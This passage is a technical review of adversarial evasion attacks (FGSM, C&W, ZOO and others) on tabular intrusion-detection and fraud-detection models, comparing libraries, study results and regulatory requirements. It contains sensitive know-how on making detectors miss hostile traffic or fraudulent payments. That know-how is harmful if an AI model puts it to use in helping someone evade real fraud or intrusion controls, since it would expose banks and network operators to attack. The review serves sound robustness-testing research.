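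CleverHans was an early library of this kind. Its developers wanted shared code because high accuracy under attack might mean either that a model is robust or that someone has programmed the attack badly. Version 2.1.0 included FGSM, C&W and nine other attacks. ZOO was not among them, but SPSA, which estimates gradients from changes in random directions, was. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* suggests how to word a result, using the example of 97.9% accuracy under FGSM with an ε of 0.3.

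*Foolbox* (2017) introduced a library built on a different idea, that the smallest change that fools a model is the best measure for comparing robustness. This measure suits C&W better than FGSM with a fixed ε. Foolbox also worked with more neural network software, such as PyTorch and Keras.

IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) brought these attacks to the models that banks and network operators often use. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) lists 17 evasion attacks, including FGSM, C&W and ZOO. According to the release notes on Safety CLI, version 1.0 added support for tabular data, all scikit-learn classifiers, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. An engineer could then attack a fraud model with a few lines of code.

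Most attacks designed for tabular data are harder to obtain. Dyrmishi and colleagues found public code for only 21 of the 61. A tester who wants one of the other 40 has to write the code from the paper's description, and a mistake in that code could make the detector look more robust than it is.

But availability doesn't explain why testers would choose these three today. The current Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) documentation lists more than 50 evasion entries, including HopSkipJump, Square and AutoAttack. The release notes for *ART 1.7.0* also announce LowProFool, an adaptation of C&W for tabular data that penalizes changes to the most important features more heavily.

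### Why ZOO became an attack on trees

Version 1.0 of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) had white-box attacks for logistic regression, support vector machines and single decision trees, but only black-box attacks for random forests and boosted trees. ART's examples use ZOO on XGBoost because boosted trees don't provide gradients.

This is a good reason to avoid FGSM but only weakly supports choosing ZOO, because the same version included the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, which need only labels. For tree ensembles, it also included a verification method that can prove that no change below a certain size will alter a record's label.

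ZOO can work on a random forest if the tester chooses suitable settings. In an ART example notebook on nbviewer, ZOO attacks a forest of ten trees that classifies handwritten digits. The forest's accuracy fell from 59.5% to 35% on 200 test images, and from 100% to 28.5% on its 200 training images.

The notebook sets h to 0.25, 2,500 times ART's default. It also allows 20 values of c with up to 100 steps each, while the default is one value and 10 steps. An engineer who copies the example therefore runs a much stronger test than one who keeps the defaults, though both would report using "ZOO from ART".

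Software examples can also lead testers to use ZOO where they don't need it. Holistic AI's tutorial *Robustness of a binary classification Model* uses ZOO and HopSkipJump to test a logistic regression on census data. The tester has that model and could calculate its gradients exactly. A query-only attack makes sense there for simulating an outsider, but it is an inefficient way to find the model's weaknesses.

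### Do the three cover different attackers?

The three seem to cover a quick attack (FGSM), a careful one (C&W) and one that needs no inside knowledge (ZOO). Alatawi gives a similar reason for using eight attacks, that they "represent gradient-based, optimization-based, and query-based adversarial methods". Different methods can expose different faults. For example, a detector whose probabilities round to exactly 1 can defeat FGSM, but C&W still gets past it by using the logits.

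However, C&W and ZOO overlap a great deal because they run almost the same search. The three also leave out PGD and any attack that needs only the model's predicted labels.

How a study uses the attacks can reduce the variety further. Alatawi ran all eight on one neural network, then tested whether the altered records also fooled the other detectors. ZOO therefore never queried those other detectors. For them, all eight attacks represent an outsider with a surrogate model, although the attacks search for changes in different ways.

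*SHIELD-IDS* (2026), which proposes a defence for intrusion detectors, justifies FGSM as the "canonical" white-box attack. It describes ZOO as slower but "far more realistic as a threat model", because an attacker can probe the detector's "decision output". That argument fits HopSkipJump better, because HopSkipJump needs only the detector's decisions, while ZOO also needs its scores.

### Can studies compare their results?

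Familiar attacks should make new results easier to compare with old ones. Raj and colleagues give a similar reason for choosing FGSM and PGD, calling their approach "consistent with established adversarial ML evaluation protocols". If a new attack had a low success rate, readers wouldn't know whether the detector was robust or the attack was weak, whereas they at least know what FGSM does.

Two engineers could both report "FGSM, ε = 0.1" and reach opposite conclusions if they used different norms. ART's FGSM can use the L1 norm (the sum of the sizes of all the changes), L2 or L∞. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, FGSM gets the toy record past the detector, as shown earlier. With an L2 budget of 0.1, the log-odds fall by only 0.1 × √14 ≈ 0.37, from 0.4 to about 0.03, so the detector still flags the record.

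ART can also run FGSM with increasing budgets and stop at the first success. On the toy record, with L∞ steps of 0.01, it would stop at 0.07. That result is a distance, like C&W's, so readers can't compare it directly with a success rate at a fixed ε.

C&W varies between libraries too. Nicolae and colleagues explain that ART version 1.0 replaced the Adam optimiser with a different search. ART's L∞ version looks for any successful change within a limit ε, while Carlini and Wagner's original looks for the smallest successful change. If a study reports only "C&W L∞", readers can't tell which of these problems the attack was solving.

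The CleverHans report recommends giving the library version, the attack and all its settings, and using the same version when comparing with earlier results. These details make a familiar attack a useful reference point, but differences in the data and its scaling can still make comparisons with earlier results misleading.

### Less expertise and less computing time

All three attacks need only a row of numbers and a model that accepts it. An engineer can run them without knowing how TCP works or how a bank calculates a customer's average purchase, so the same code works on network flows, card payments and census records.

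Attacks that follow the rules of a domain take more preparation. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that in 28 of the 53 papers, researchers tried to preserve relationships between columns, such as a total that must equal the sum of its parts. Researchers wrote these rules by hand in 14 papers and extracted them automatically in only five.

Using standard distances, or norms, avoids that work. The review found that 34 papers used norms in their attack objectives, and suggests this is partly because norms fit existing attack methods and there is no standard alternative. Using them also limits what a result shows. Alatawi altered scaled NetFlow fields directly and describes the study as "feature-level robustness analysis rather than packet-level attack realizability".

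Speed is a much clearer advantage for FGSM than for the other two. Nicolae and colleagues call its efficiency its "main advantage" and note that it can process many records at once. This makes it popular for training models on altered records, which requires many of them. The CleverHans report describes C&W as "often much slower than others", though testers can save time by fixing the constant c instead of searching for it.

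ZOO's running time is a problem on large datasets. In the ART notebook, the attack took about 0.9 seconds per record on a table with only two columns, and 1.5 to 2.8 seconds per digit. Alatawi's test set contained 25,653 altered records for each attack. At the notebook's speeds, ZOO would take 6 to 20 hours to produce that many, although better hardware or different settings could change this considerably.

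The computation each attack needs therefore helps explain why FGSM is common and ZOO is rare. It doesn't justify testing only with FGSM, because PGD is also practical, at 40 gradient calculations per record for a 40-step attack. Yet PGD appears in fewer than half as many of Alatawi's 29 studies as FGSM does.

### What official texts require

Official guidance gives testers no reason to choose these three attacks. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes many attacks by name, but it is voluntary and does not set a test that detectors must pass.

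The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is binding but less specific. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this includes measures against "adversarial examples or model evasion". The article doesn't name FGSM, C&W, ZOO or any other attack. Under the same article, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness.

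Many of the detectors discussed here probably fall outside that requirement. The Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A model trained on data like German Credit could therefore be high-risk when a bank uses it to assess loan applicants, while a card-fraud detector would not be under the same heading.

The heading relevant to intrusion detectors covers safety components of critical infrastructure. According to Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory introduction, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Article 15 doesn't require an operator to run these three attacks, though the operator may still have security duties under other laws.

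### Convenience or a useful minimum?

Researchers sometimes use an attack because it is available, without showing that it suits their model or attacker. In its abstract, *Foe for Fraud* (2025) justifies its study by saying that attacks on fraud-detection tables remain "largely unexplored". This is a good reason to test fraud detectors, but it doesn't explain why gradient-based attacks are the right ones.

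Tests better matched to tree-based detectors are practical. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested tree-based intrusion detectors with SimBA, a query attack that tries the largest allowed increase or decrease in one feature at a time. SimBA can jump over a narrow range of values that would evade a tree, so the study added a search that accounts for the trees' thresholds. It then used Kantchelian and colleagues' exact method to check for evasions that require changing several features together. The trees held up well, and the exact check showed that this wasn't due to weak searches.

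Defenders of the older attacks can argue that a common minimum test still catches weak models. A high FGSM success rate at a reasonable budget can reveal a serious problem in seconds, before anyone builds a network-specific attack. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses FGSM alongside a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce altered records. FGSM makes sense as a quick check alongside other tests.

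The argument is strong for FGSM on neural networks and linear models. It is weaker for ZOO on trees, because ZOO with a small step size h can miss even the simple weakness of the tree with only one test.

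## What have the tests shown about intrusion detectors?

Detectors that classify unaltered traffic almost perfectly often miss most hostile flows once an attack has altered them. Studies have found this with neural networks, linear models and tree ensembles. Their results differ on which attack does the most damage and which detector is hardest to fool, partly because the studies count successes differently.

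### Eight attacks on fifteen detectors

Alatawi used a neural network with two hidden layers as the surrogate and attacked it with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, JSMA, ZOO, HopSkipJump and two versions of C&W, then gave the altered flows to the surrogate and fourteen other detectors. The data were 6.3 million flows from NF-UQ-NIDS, 82% of them normal, with every column scaled from 0 to 1. The attacks changed table values rather than real packets.

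Average recall on hostile flows fell from 0.87 to 0.67. This understates the damage, because the second figure covers 205,224 altered hostile flows and 230,879 unaltered ones. If the detectors still caught 87% of the unaltered flows, they caught only about 44% of the altered ones:

(230,879 × 0.87 + 205,224 × 0.44) / 436,103 ≈ 0.67.

The average success rate was therefore about 0.56, which matches the figure in the body of the paper. The abstract gives 0.41 and doesn't explain the difference.

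The same calculation gives an approximate success rate for each detector, averaged over the eight attacks:

| Detector | Recall, unaltered flows | Recall, mixed flows | Success rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate neural network | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Single decision tree | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
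| XGBoost | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Logistic regression | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Second neural network | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| LightGBM | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

The surrogate did worst, as expected, because the attacks were aimed at it. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple linear classifier, missed 57% of hostile flows before anyone altered them, so the small difference between its two recall figures (0.07) doesn't show that it is robust.

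XGBoost and LightGBM both use boosted trees, yet the attacks succeeded about twice as often on XGBoost. LightGBM may have done better partly because it raised more alarms. Its recall and balanced accuracy imply that it flagged about 6% of normal flows, compared with about 1% for the random forest.

Alatawi also combines three measures into a "Robustness Index" that runs from 0 to 1:

(balanced accuracy + macro F1 − attack success rate + 1) / 3.

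F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro F1 averages it over the classes. The fifteen detectors average 0.68 on this index. A detector that flagged every flow would be useless, though impossible to evade, and would still score about 0.58 on this test set, so the index is hard to interpret without the measures used to calculate it.

### Why did C&W do worse than FGSM?

PGD, FGSM and DeepFool had median success rates of 0.82 to 0.88 across the detectors. HopSkipJump averaged 0.53 and the L2 version of C&W 0.47. ZOO did worse, and JSMA and the L∞ version of C&W had the lowest medians. C&W fooled the detectors less often than FGSM, even though it usually finds smaller changes.

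A likely reason is that C&W with a small κ stops just past the surrogate's boundary, as it did in the toy example, while FGSM often goes well past it. This is an inference, because Alatawi reports only "a consistent ART configuration" without giving κ or ε.

DeepFool complicates this explanation, because it also looks for a small change but transferred about as well as FGSM. It may have made a larger change than it needed to. DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary from the slope of the surrogate's scores, and these scores are probabilities because the surrogate's last layer converts logits to probabilities. Suppose the surrogate gives a flow a 0.99 probability of being an attack. The gap between its two probabilities is 0.98, but the slope of that gap with respect to the log-odds is only about 0.02. DeepFool would estimate that the log-odds must fall by about 49 (0.98 / 0.02), when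 a fall of 4.6 is enough. A change that large could easily fool other detectors too.

C&W may also have failed on the surrogate itself. The eight attacks' average success rate there was 0.82, about what it would be if one attack never worked, another failed on two flows in five, and the other six always worked. When an attack fails to find a change that works, it usually returns the original record, which has little chance of fooling any detector. Each attack's success rate on the surrogate would show how much of C&W's low score came from poor transfer and how much from a poor search.

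ZOO's low score needs similar caution, because it too measures only transfer from the surrogate.

### When the attack queries the detector

*RobEns* (Alkadi et al., 2024) tested six detectors on three datasets, two from internet-connected devices and one, UNSW-NB15, from general network traffic. It ran ZOO and HopSkipJump by querying each detector directly, and it made the FGSM and C&W examples on a surrogate model trained on the detector's outputs. FGSM had an L∞ budget of 0.1, and C&W and ZOO used a confidence parameter of κ = 0.

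The table shows percentage accuracy on ToN-IoT, a dataset of device traffic with nine classes. The voting and stacked models both combine the support vector machine, logistic regression and neural network. Voting averages their predictions or takes the majority, while stacking trains another model on those predictions.

| Detector | Unaltered | FGSM | C&W | ZOO | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
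| Support vector machine | 97.3 | 39.4 | 4.2 | 97.3 | 1.5 |
| Logistic regression | 97.2 | 56.4 | 83.4 | 65.3 | 1.2 |
| Neural network | 100.0 | 59.5 | 32.6 | 63.8 | 6.5 |
| Random forest | 100.0 | 65.6 | 69.3 | 99.7 | 72.1 |
| Voting model | 98.0 | 57.3 | 2.8 | 97.8 | 1.5 |
| Stacked model | 100.0 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 75.4 | 0.0 |

ZOO had almost no effect on the support vector machine, the random forest or the voting model. HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted labels, brought two of the three below 2%. Since an attack with less information did far better, ZOO's failure is no evidence that these detectors are robust.

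Flat scores would explain all three failures. The scores of a majority vote and a random forest change in steps, and support vector machine software may return only a label unless the user asks for probabilities. ZOO lowered accuracy by more than 30 points on logistic regression and the neural network, which have smooth scores.

C&W's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that small changes transfer badly. With κ = 0, C&W did more damage than FGSM to the support vector machine, the neural network and the voting model, but less to the other three detectors. Averaged over all six, C&W did more damage on ToN-IoT, FGSM did more on UNSW-NB15, and the two were almost equal on Edge-IIoT. A surrogate trained on the target's outputs may have had a decision boundary close enough to the target's for small changes to transfer.

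These figures also don't measure evasion the way Alatawi's do. Alkadi and colleagues define the success rate as 1 minus accuracy, so any wrong class counts. If the detector labels an altered password attack as a scan, that counts as a success even though the detector still raises an alarm. The rate also includes errors the detector already makes on unaltered flows. On UNSW-NB15, the random forest's accuracy under ZOO was 83.6%, a success rate of 16.4%. But the forest already got 14.2% of unaltered flows wrong, so ZOO added only about two percentage points.

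The forest's accuracy under HopSkipJump is also doubtful because it is listed as 72.14% on both ToN-IoT and Edge-IIoT, which may be a copying error.

Sirait and Triwinarko followed up this work in *Robustness of Tree-Based Machine Learning Algorithms Against Adversarial Examples*, testing a random forest and XGBoost on ToN-IoT. They merged the hostile classes into one and attacked 1,000 flows that each model had classified correctly, which removes both counting problems. ZOO, with up to 30 steps for each of five values of c, succeeded on none of the flows.

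They then tried a genetic attack, which doesn't need slopes. It keeps a population of 40 altered copies of a flow. In each generation, it favours the copies that most reduce the model's confidence in the right label, then combines and randomly changes them. With an L∞ budget of 0.1 and up to 100 generations, it fooled XGBoost on every flow, while ZOO had fooled the same detector on none.

The random forest's result depended on how the table was prepared. The genetic attack never succeeded when each category had its own yes-or-no column, but it succeeded on 99.9% of flows when each category was a single number and the columns were standardised. The encoding and scaling changed together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. If columns with large values, such as byte counts, were left unscaled in the first version, the attack could hardly have changed them with a budget of 0.1.

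### Is a random forest fragile or robust?

Raj and colleagues conclude that random forests are the most fragile detectors they tested, while Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi, in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation*, conclude that a random forest is the most stable. Both teams trained forests that were more than 99% accurate and attacked them with FGSM and PGD through a neural surrogate.

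Raj and colleagues used ACI-IoT-2023, a set of 1.2 million flows from internet-connected devices, with z-score scaling. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi used CICIDS2017 with min-max scaling and corrected altered values, such as negative counts, that broke some basic rules. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Detector and budget | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, ε = 0.01 (Raj) | 99.98 | 26.8 | 26.9 |
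| Forest, ε = 0.1 (Raj) | 99.98 | 26.6 | 28.0 |
| Forest, ε = 0.01 (Aoudi) | 99.87 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Forest, ε = 0.05 (Aoudi) | 99.87 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Neural network, ε = 0.01 (Aoudi) | 98.17 | 80.6 | 69.3 |
| Neural network, ε = 0.05 (Aoudi) | 98.17 | 64.4 | 30.8 |

In both studies, the forest's accuracy fell at the smallest budget and barely changed at larger ones, which suggests that the forest gave nearly every altered flow the same label. In Raj and colleagues' test set, 66,299 of 246,283 flows (26.9%) were benign, so a detector that called every flow benign would have 26.9% accuracy and a weighted F1 of 0.114. Under FGSM, their forest had nearly the same scores, with an accuracy of 26.6% to 26.8% and an F1 of 0.112 to 0.116.

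About 80% of the flows in CICIDS2017 are benign, so a detector that labels every flow benign would score about 80% there. The forest that "collapsed" and the forest that stayed "stable" could both have missed almost every altered attack. This is an inference from the totals, and recall on hostile flows alone would show whether they did.

A second result from Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi supports the same conclusion. They tested the detectors trained on CICIDS2017 on one day of traffic from a 2018 dataset, in which 72.6% of flows were benign. The forest's accuracy was 72.0% both without an attack and under FGSM and PGD. They describe it as almost entirely unaffected, but a forest that already missed every hostile flow would also be unaffected, because the attack could not make it miss any more. Logistic regression was only 8% accurate on the new traffic, and FGSM raised its accuracy to 33%.

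If the forest in Raj and colleagues' study did fail this badly at ε = 0.01, the timestamp among its inputs may be part of the reason. In a staged dataset, each kind of attack happens at a scheduled time, so a tree can learn the schedule instead of the traffic. If a recording covers five days evenly, its timestamps have a standard deviation of about 35 hours, and a budget of 0.01 moves each flow by about 21 minutes. That could be enough to move a flow out of the period the forest associates with an attack. An intruder could do the same by waiting 21 minutes, so this weakness would come more from the experiment than from random forests in general.

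Both studies altered benign flows as well as hostile ones. An intruder has no reason to make normal traffic look hostile, but false alarms lower accuracy just as missed attacks do. For the two neural networks that Raj and colleagues attacked directly, F1 fell the most on benign traffic, from nearly 1 to about 0.2 under FGSM at ε = 0.1. They recommend one of these networks over the forest for live use, but the accuracy figures don't show which of the two would let fewer intruders through.

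Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi also ran ZOO on their forest and logistic regression, with a limit of 0.03 on each feature. It lowered the forest's accuracy by 4.8 points and left logistic regression's unchanged. The search updated four features in each of 10 rounds, so it could change at most 40 of the 78 features. FGSM, applied through a surrogate with the same limit, had lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 22 points, so ZOO's lack of effect on that model is a sign that the search was too short.

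### Rankings that change with the data

Rigaki and Elragal ran one of the earlier tests in 2017, using FGSM and JSMA on NSL-KDD. Pacheco and Sun (2021) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Comparative Study on Contemporary Intrusion Detection Datasets* that the attacks lowered the accuracy of a linear support vector machine by 27% and a random forest by 18%.

Pacheco and Sun tested whether newer data would give similar results. They used FGSM, C&W and JSMA to alter records so that a neural network would label them "normal", then ran three other detectors on the altered records. They used the attacks' default settings in CleverHans and averaged ten runs. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each detector lost to FGSM and C&W on two datasets. One of these, Bot-IoT, contains traffic from networks of hijacked devices.

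| Detector | UNSW-NB15, FGSM | UNSW-NB15, C&W | Bot-IoT, FGSM | Bot-IoT, C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (attacked directly) | 33 | 51 | 53 | 47 |
| Support vector machine | 44 | 37 | 54 | 46 |
| Decision tree | 40 | 46 | 51 | 34 |
| Random forest | 30 | 32 | 52 | 39 |

On average, C&W did more damage than FGSM on UNSW-NB15 but less on Bot-IoT. C&W also harmed the decision tree more than the support vector machine on UNSW-NB15 but less on Bot-IoT. The attacks and their settings were the same for both datasets, so much of the apparent difference between attacks or between models depends on the data.

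Pacheco and Sun suggest that Bot-IoT was more vulnerable because it had fewer features after encoding, 65 compared with 206 in the other dataset. Comparing two datasets can't establish this, because they also differ in their hostile traffic, number of classes and baseline accuracy. For a linear model, having fewer features should instead reduce vulnerability, because FGSM gets stronger as features are added.

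How much an adversarial attack weakens a detector also depends on the kind of hostile traffic. Raj and colleagues report that the F1 score for reconnaissance, such as port scans and ping sweeps, fell by up to 78%, while the score for brute-force password guessing fell by as little as 0.04%. A detector could therefore look much weaker when tested on a dataset full of scans than on one full of password guessing.

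The studies also scaled their data differently. Raj and colleagues used z-scores, while Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi used min-max scaling, so the same budget of ε = 0.01 allowed different changes in each study.

The choice of surrogate can also determine which detector looks weakest. Alatawi used one neural network to attack all the others, which favours detectors that learned a different boundary from that network. Alkadi and colleagues trained surrogates on the targets' outputs, which removes some of that advantage. In Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi's study, the surrogate was the same type of neural network as one of the targets. PGD at ε = 0.05 cut that target's accuracy by 67 points but a convolutional network's by only 14. The convolutional network may be more robust, or the surrogate may have been a poor copy of it.

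The attacks differed in computing time as well as damage. On UNSW-NB15, Pacheco and Sun needed 5 seconds to generate the FGSM records and 51 minutes to generate the C&W records. C&W made smaller changes, but it still altered 65% of the columns in an average record, compared with 78% for FGSM.

### Training on the attacks

Several of these studies also retrained their detectors on altered flows, which is called adversarial training. Alatawi's retrained detectors could label a flow "normal", "attack" or "adversarial". An altered flow counted as a success for the attacker only if the detector labeled it "normal".

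The average success rate of the attacks fell from 56% to 25%, but the benefit was uneven. FGSM succeeded only 3% of the time and PGD 5%, while ZOO still succeeded 44% of the time and the L∞ version of C&W 39%. An ensemble of adversarially trained LightGBM models did much better, stopping every altered flow from seven of the attacks and letting through 27% of ZOO's, for an average success rate of 3%.

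Combining ordinary detectors without this training didn't help in the same way. Detectors that share a weakness will often be wrong together. Alatawi built three ensembles from the nine ordinary detectors that did best on unaltered flows, and their average success rates were 0.52, 0.55 and 0.60. FGSM got past them 95% of the time.

The trained ensemble may have learned to recognise the attack software more than to resist evasion. Alatawi trained a separate classifier to identify which of the eight attacks had altered a flow, and it was right 97% of the time, with an F1 score of 1.00 for FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and ZOO. The altered rows must therefore carry clear marks of how they were made, such as the fractions of a packet that FGSM can leave in a flow. Since Alatawi altered only hostile flows, a detector could do very well by flagging any row that looked tampered with. The training and test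 rows also came from the same eight attacks on the same surrogate. An intruder who lengthened a real connection would not leave fractional packets.

Alkadi and colleagues found that, after adversarial training, some of their detectors were more accurate on altered flows than on unaltered ones. They attribute this problem to label leakage, in which the attack uses the true label to choose its changes and so leaves a trace of that label in the altered flow.

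The toy detector shows how this can happen. FGSM lowers the packet rate of a hostile record and raises that of a normal one, because the loss gradient has opposite signs for the two labels. Suppose one column is a yes-or-no flag with a positive weight. With ε = 0.1, a value of 0.9 can only be a 1 that FGSM moved down, so the record was hostile. A value of 0.1 can only be a 0 that FGSM moved up, so the record was normal. A detector trained on such rows can determine the label from the flag alone.

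Alatawi's classifier identified ZOO's records almost perfectly, while the trained ensemble classified 27% of them as normal. These results aren't directly comparable, because the classifier only had to distinguish ZOO's records from those of seven other attacks, whereas the ensemble had to distinguish them from more than a million normal flows.

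## What have the tests shown about fraud detectors?

In one study, attacks evaded a laboratory model on every record, but only about one in seven altered frauds got past a live system. Researchers have tested fraud detectors less often than intrusion detectors, and *FraudBench* (2026) describes the work as fragmented across datasets, models, attacks, defences and metrics. Some of the best-known results come from loan applications rather than payments.

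### From 0% to 100% by correcting a threshold

In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues adapted ZOO, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump to fraud detection. They trained XGBoost on the German Credit dataset and treated its 300 rejected loan applications as frauds. An attack succeeded if it altered a correctly rejected application so that the model accepted it.

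The model rejected any application with a risk score above 0.192. This low threshold raised recall on the validation data from 38% to 95% but lowered precision from 67% to 43%. On the test data, the model correctly rejected 82 applications, which became the targets of the attacks.

The standard versions of all three attacks in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) had a success rate of 0%. They assumed a threshold of 0.5, so they stopped once the score fell below that, even though the model would still reject a score of 0.45. ZOO's loss has the same assumption built in, because it reaches zero when the two labels are equally likely. Cartella and colleagues replaced it with

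f(x) = max(p − 0.192, −κ),

where p is the risk score. Once they had corrected the threshold, all three attacks succeeded on all 82 applications.

The original 0% was therefore not evidence of robustness. The probability threshold of 0.192 corresponds to log-odds of −1.44. With that threshold, the toy detector's hostile record would have to move 0.49 to pass, instead of 0.107. A tester could also keep ZOO's original loss and set κ to at least 1.44.

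The attacks still produced impossible values, such as fractions in yes-or-no fields. Cartella and colleagues corrected these during the search and locked four fields that they assumed an applicant couldn't change, including age and credit history. They also assumed that human reviewers would check ten of the 20 fields, and designed a custom norm to steer the attacks away from those. It multiplies the change in each field by

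αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv].

Here h is 1 for a checked field and 0 for an unchecked one, v is the field's importance to the model, and α and β set the weight of each part. If α and β are both 0.5, a change to a checked field with an importance of 0.8 has a weight of 0.9, while the same change to an equally important unchecked field has a weight of 0.1. The attack therefore favours fields that influence the model but that reviewers don't check.

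The table shows how many checked fields each attack changed across the 82 applications, out of a possible 820.

| Attack | Impossible values before correction | Checked fields changed, standard norm | Custom norm | Custom norm and locked fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 47.6% | 592 | 214 | 228 |
| HopSkipJump | 87.0% | 554 | 465 | 418 |
| ZOO | 1.6% | 159 | 133 | 153 |

The custom norm affected the Boundary Attack most. Even without the norm, ZOO changed only about two checked fields per application. In one case, ZOO lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127 by changing only the status of the applicant's current account.

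ZOO got a perfect score in Cartella and colleagues' test but never fooled XGBoost in Sirait and Triwinarko's. It is hard to tell why the results differ so much, because Cartella and colleagues don't report h, the step that ZOO uses to estimate slopes.

Using loan applications also makes an attack's success harder to interpret. Someone who asks for a smaller loan may be a better risk, so the model could be right to accept the altered application. A payment on a stolen card, by contrast, is fraudulent whatever its amount.

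### Why did only 13.6% pass in production?

Cartella and colleagues also used a surrogate model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to a system in commercial use. The production model gave 35 of the altered transactions (80%) lower risk scores than the originals, but the system automatically accepted only six (13.6%).

The 100% and 13.6% figures come from different problems, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much success the attacks lose in transfer. German Credit has no deployed system to attack, and Cartella and colleagues kept the details of the production case confidential. Transfer probably still explains much of the gap. On German Credit, the attacks could query the target model until it accepted the application, while the production attack had to rely on a surrogate whose decision boundary only approximated the real one.

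The scores support this explanation. Most of the changes lowered the score but not by enough, as happens when an attack stops just past the surrogate's boundary. Cartella and colleagues plan to aim for a lower score on the surrogate, which would have much the same effect as raising κ.

The production system may also have used rules or data that the surrogate lacked. The 13.6% counts only transactions accepted automatically, so human reviewers might have approved some of the other 38. But Cartella and colleagues don't say whether the system had flagged all 44 originals, so some of the six might have passed without changes. With so few transactions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 27%.

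### FGSM on card payments

*Foe for Fraud* tested FGSM on a logistic regression trained on the European credit-card dataset. At ε = 2.2, recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56.

That budget is very uneven because the attack used unscaled columns. In the study's example, it moved the payment time by 2.2 seconds and reduced the amount from 19.73 to 17.53. It also changed V28 by 2.2, nearly seven times that column's standard deviation of about 0.33. A fraudster also couldn't set V1 to V28 directly, because each is a mixture of several hidden fields.

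Recall stayed at 0.56 when ε increased further. This is odd for a linear model, because increasing ε should lower the log-odds of fraud proportionally until the model classifies every fraud as legitimate. *Foe for Fraud* suggests that very large changes may stop affecting the classification, but that doesn't easily explain the result for a linear model, which has only one decision boundary.

Rounding could also cause FGSM to fail. As with defensive distillation, FGSM can't alter a fraud whose predicted probability rounds to 1, which happens at log-odds above about 17 in a 32-bit calculation. If rounding is the cause, the model is weaker than the test suggests.

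The study then tested a random forest on the 36 altered frauds that had got past the logistic regression, and 34 (94%) got past the random forest too. This transfer rate excludes the frauds that FGSM couldn't get past the first model. The logistic regression had originally caught about 90 frauds, so the attack got about 38% of those past both models.

The conditions also favoured transfer, because both models learned from the same data and the changes were large. It isn't clear how much the gradient contributed without a comparison to random changes of the same size.

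### What does a 5% rise in expected loss mean?

In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) tried to express the damage from attacks in money. Baviskar attacked a small neural network with FGSM and a ten-step PGD, using ε = 0.05 on standardised columns. The paper presents the method as suitable for fraud detection too, but the reported results are for loan defaults.

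| Data | ROC area | Accuracy | Expected loss (notional units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.735 | 81.3% | 15,071 |
| FGSM | 0.658 | 75.6% | 15,833 |
| PGD | 0.658 | 74.3% | 15,841 |

Baviskar calculates the expected loss on each loan by multiplying together the predicted probability of default, the amount owed and the share of that amount the lender would lose. The 5% rise therefore shows that the model predicts more defaults, but not that the lender would lose 5% more money.

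The attack pushes every prediction in the wrong direction, so reliable borrowers look riskier and unreliable ones look safer. Suppose a bank has 100 loans of 100 euros each and loses the full amount of any loan that defaults. If the model gives 80 reliable borrowers a default probability of 0.2 and 20 unreliable ones 0.5, the expected loss is 2,600 euros. Shifting every probability by 0.05 in the wrong direction raises this to 2,900 euros.

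Dishonest borrowers would alter only their own applications. The 20 unreliable borrowers would then have a probability of 0.45, and the expected loss would fall to 2,500 euros. The bank's forecast would improve, but the bank would become more likely to lend to people who won't repay.

Baviskar reports that adversarial training reduced some of the damage from PGD. Under attack, the expected loss was lower, and calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual default rates, fell from about 0.081 to 0.03. But PGD still lowered the ROC area, which measures how well the model ranks borrowers, by about 0.077, as much as before. Adversarial training had raised the area only from 0.735 to 0.743 on unaltered data and from 0.658 to 0.666 under PGD.

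### One change affects several columns

Some columns in payment data depend on the customer's or shop's history, so a fraudster who changes one detail can change several columns at once. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023), Melo, Bravo and colleagues simulated this at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company.

The payment of 59.15 from the Fraud Detection Handbook was the customer's sixth in a day, and the six averaged 29.14. If the fraudster reduces the payment to 20, the average falls to about 22.6. If the fraudster instead waits until the other five purchases are more than a day old, the count falls to 1 and the average rises to 59.15. FGSM would change the amount, count and average as if they were independent.

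Changing a count directly is even harder in practice. Melo and colleagues give the example of raising a card's count of daily transactions from 5 to 12. The attacker would have to move several other transactions into the same day, which would also change the history columns for those transactions.

The fraudster's payment of 20 also becomes part of the card's history, so it affects the row for the next payment. A test that alters one finished row at a time misses this effect. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) add in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that most attacks are designed for a fixed system, whereas fraud detectors have to adapt as customers' habits change.

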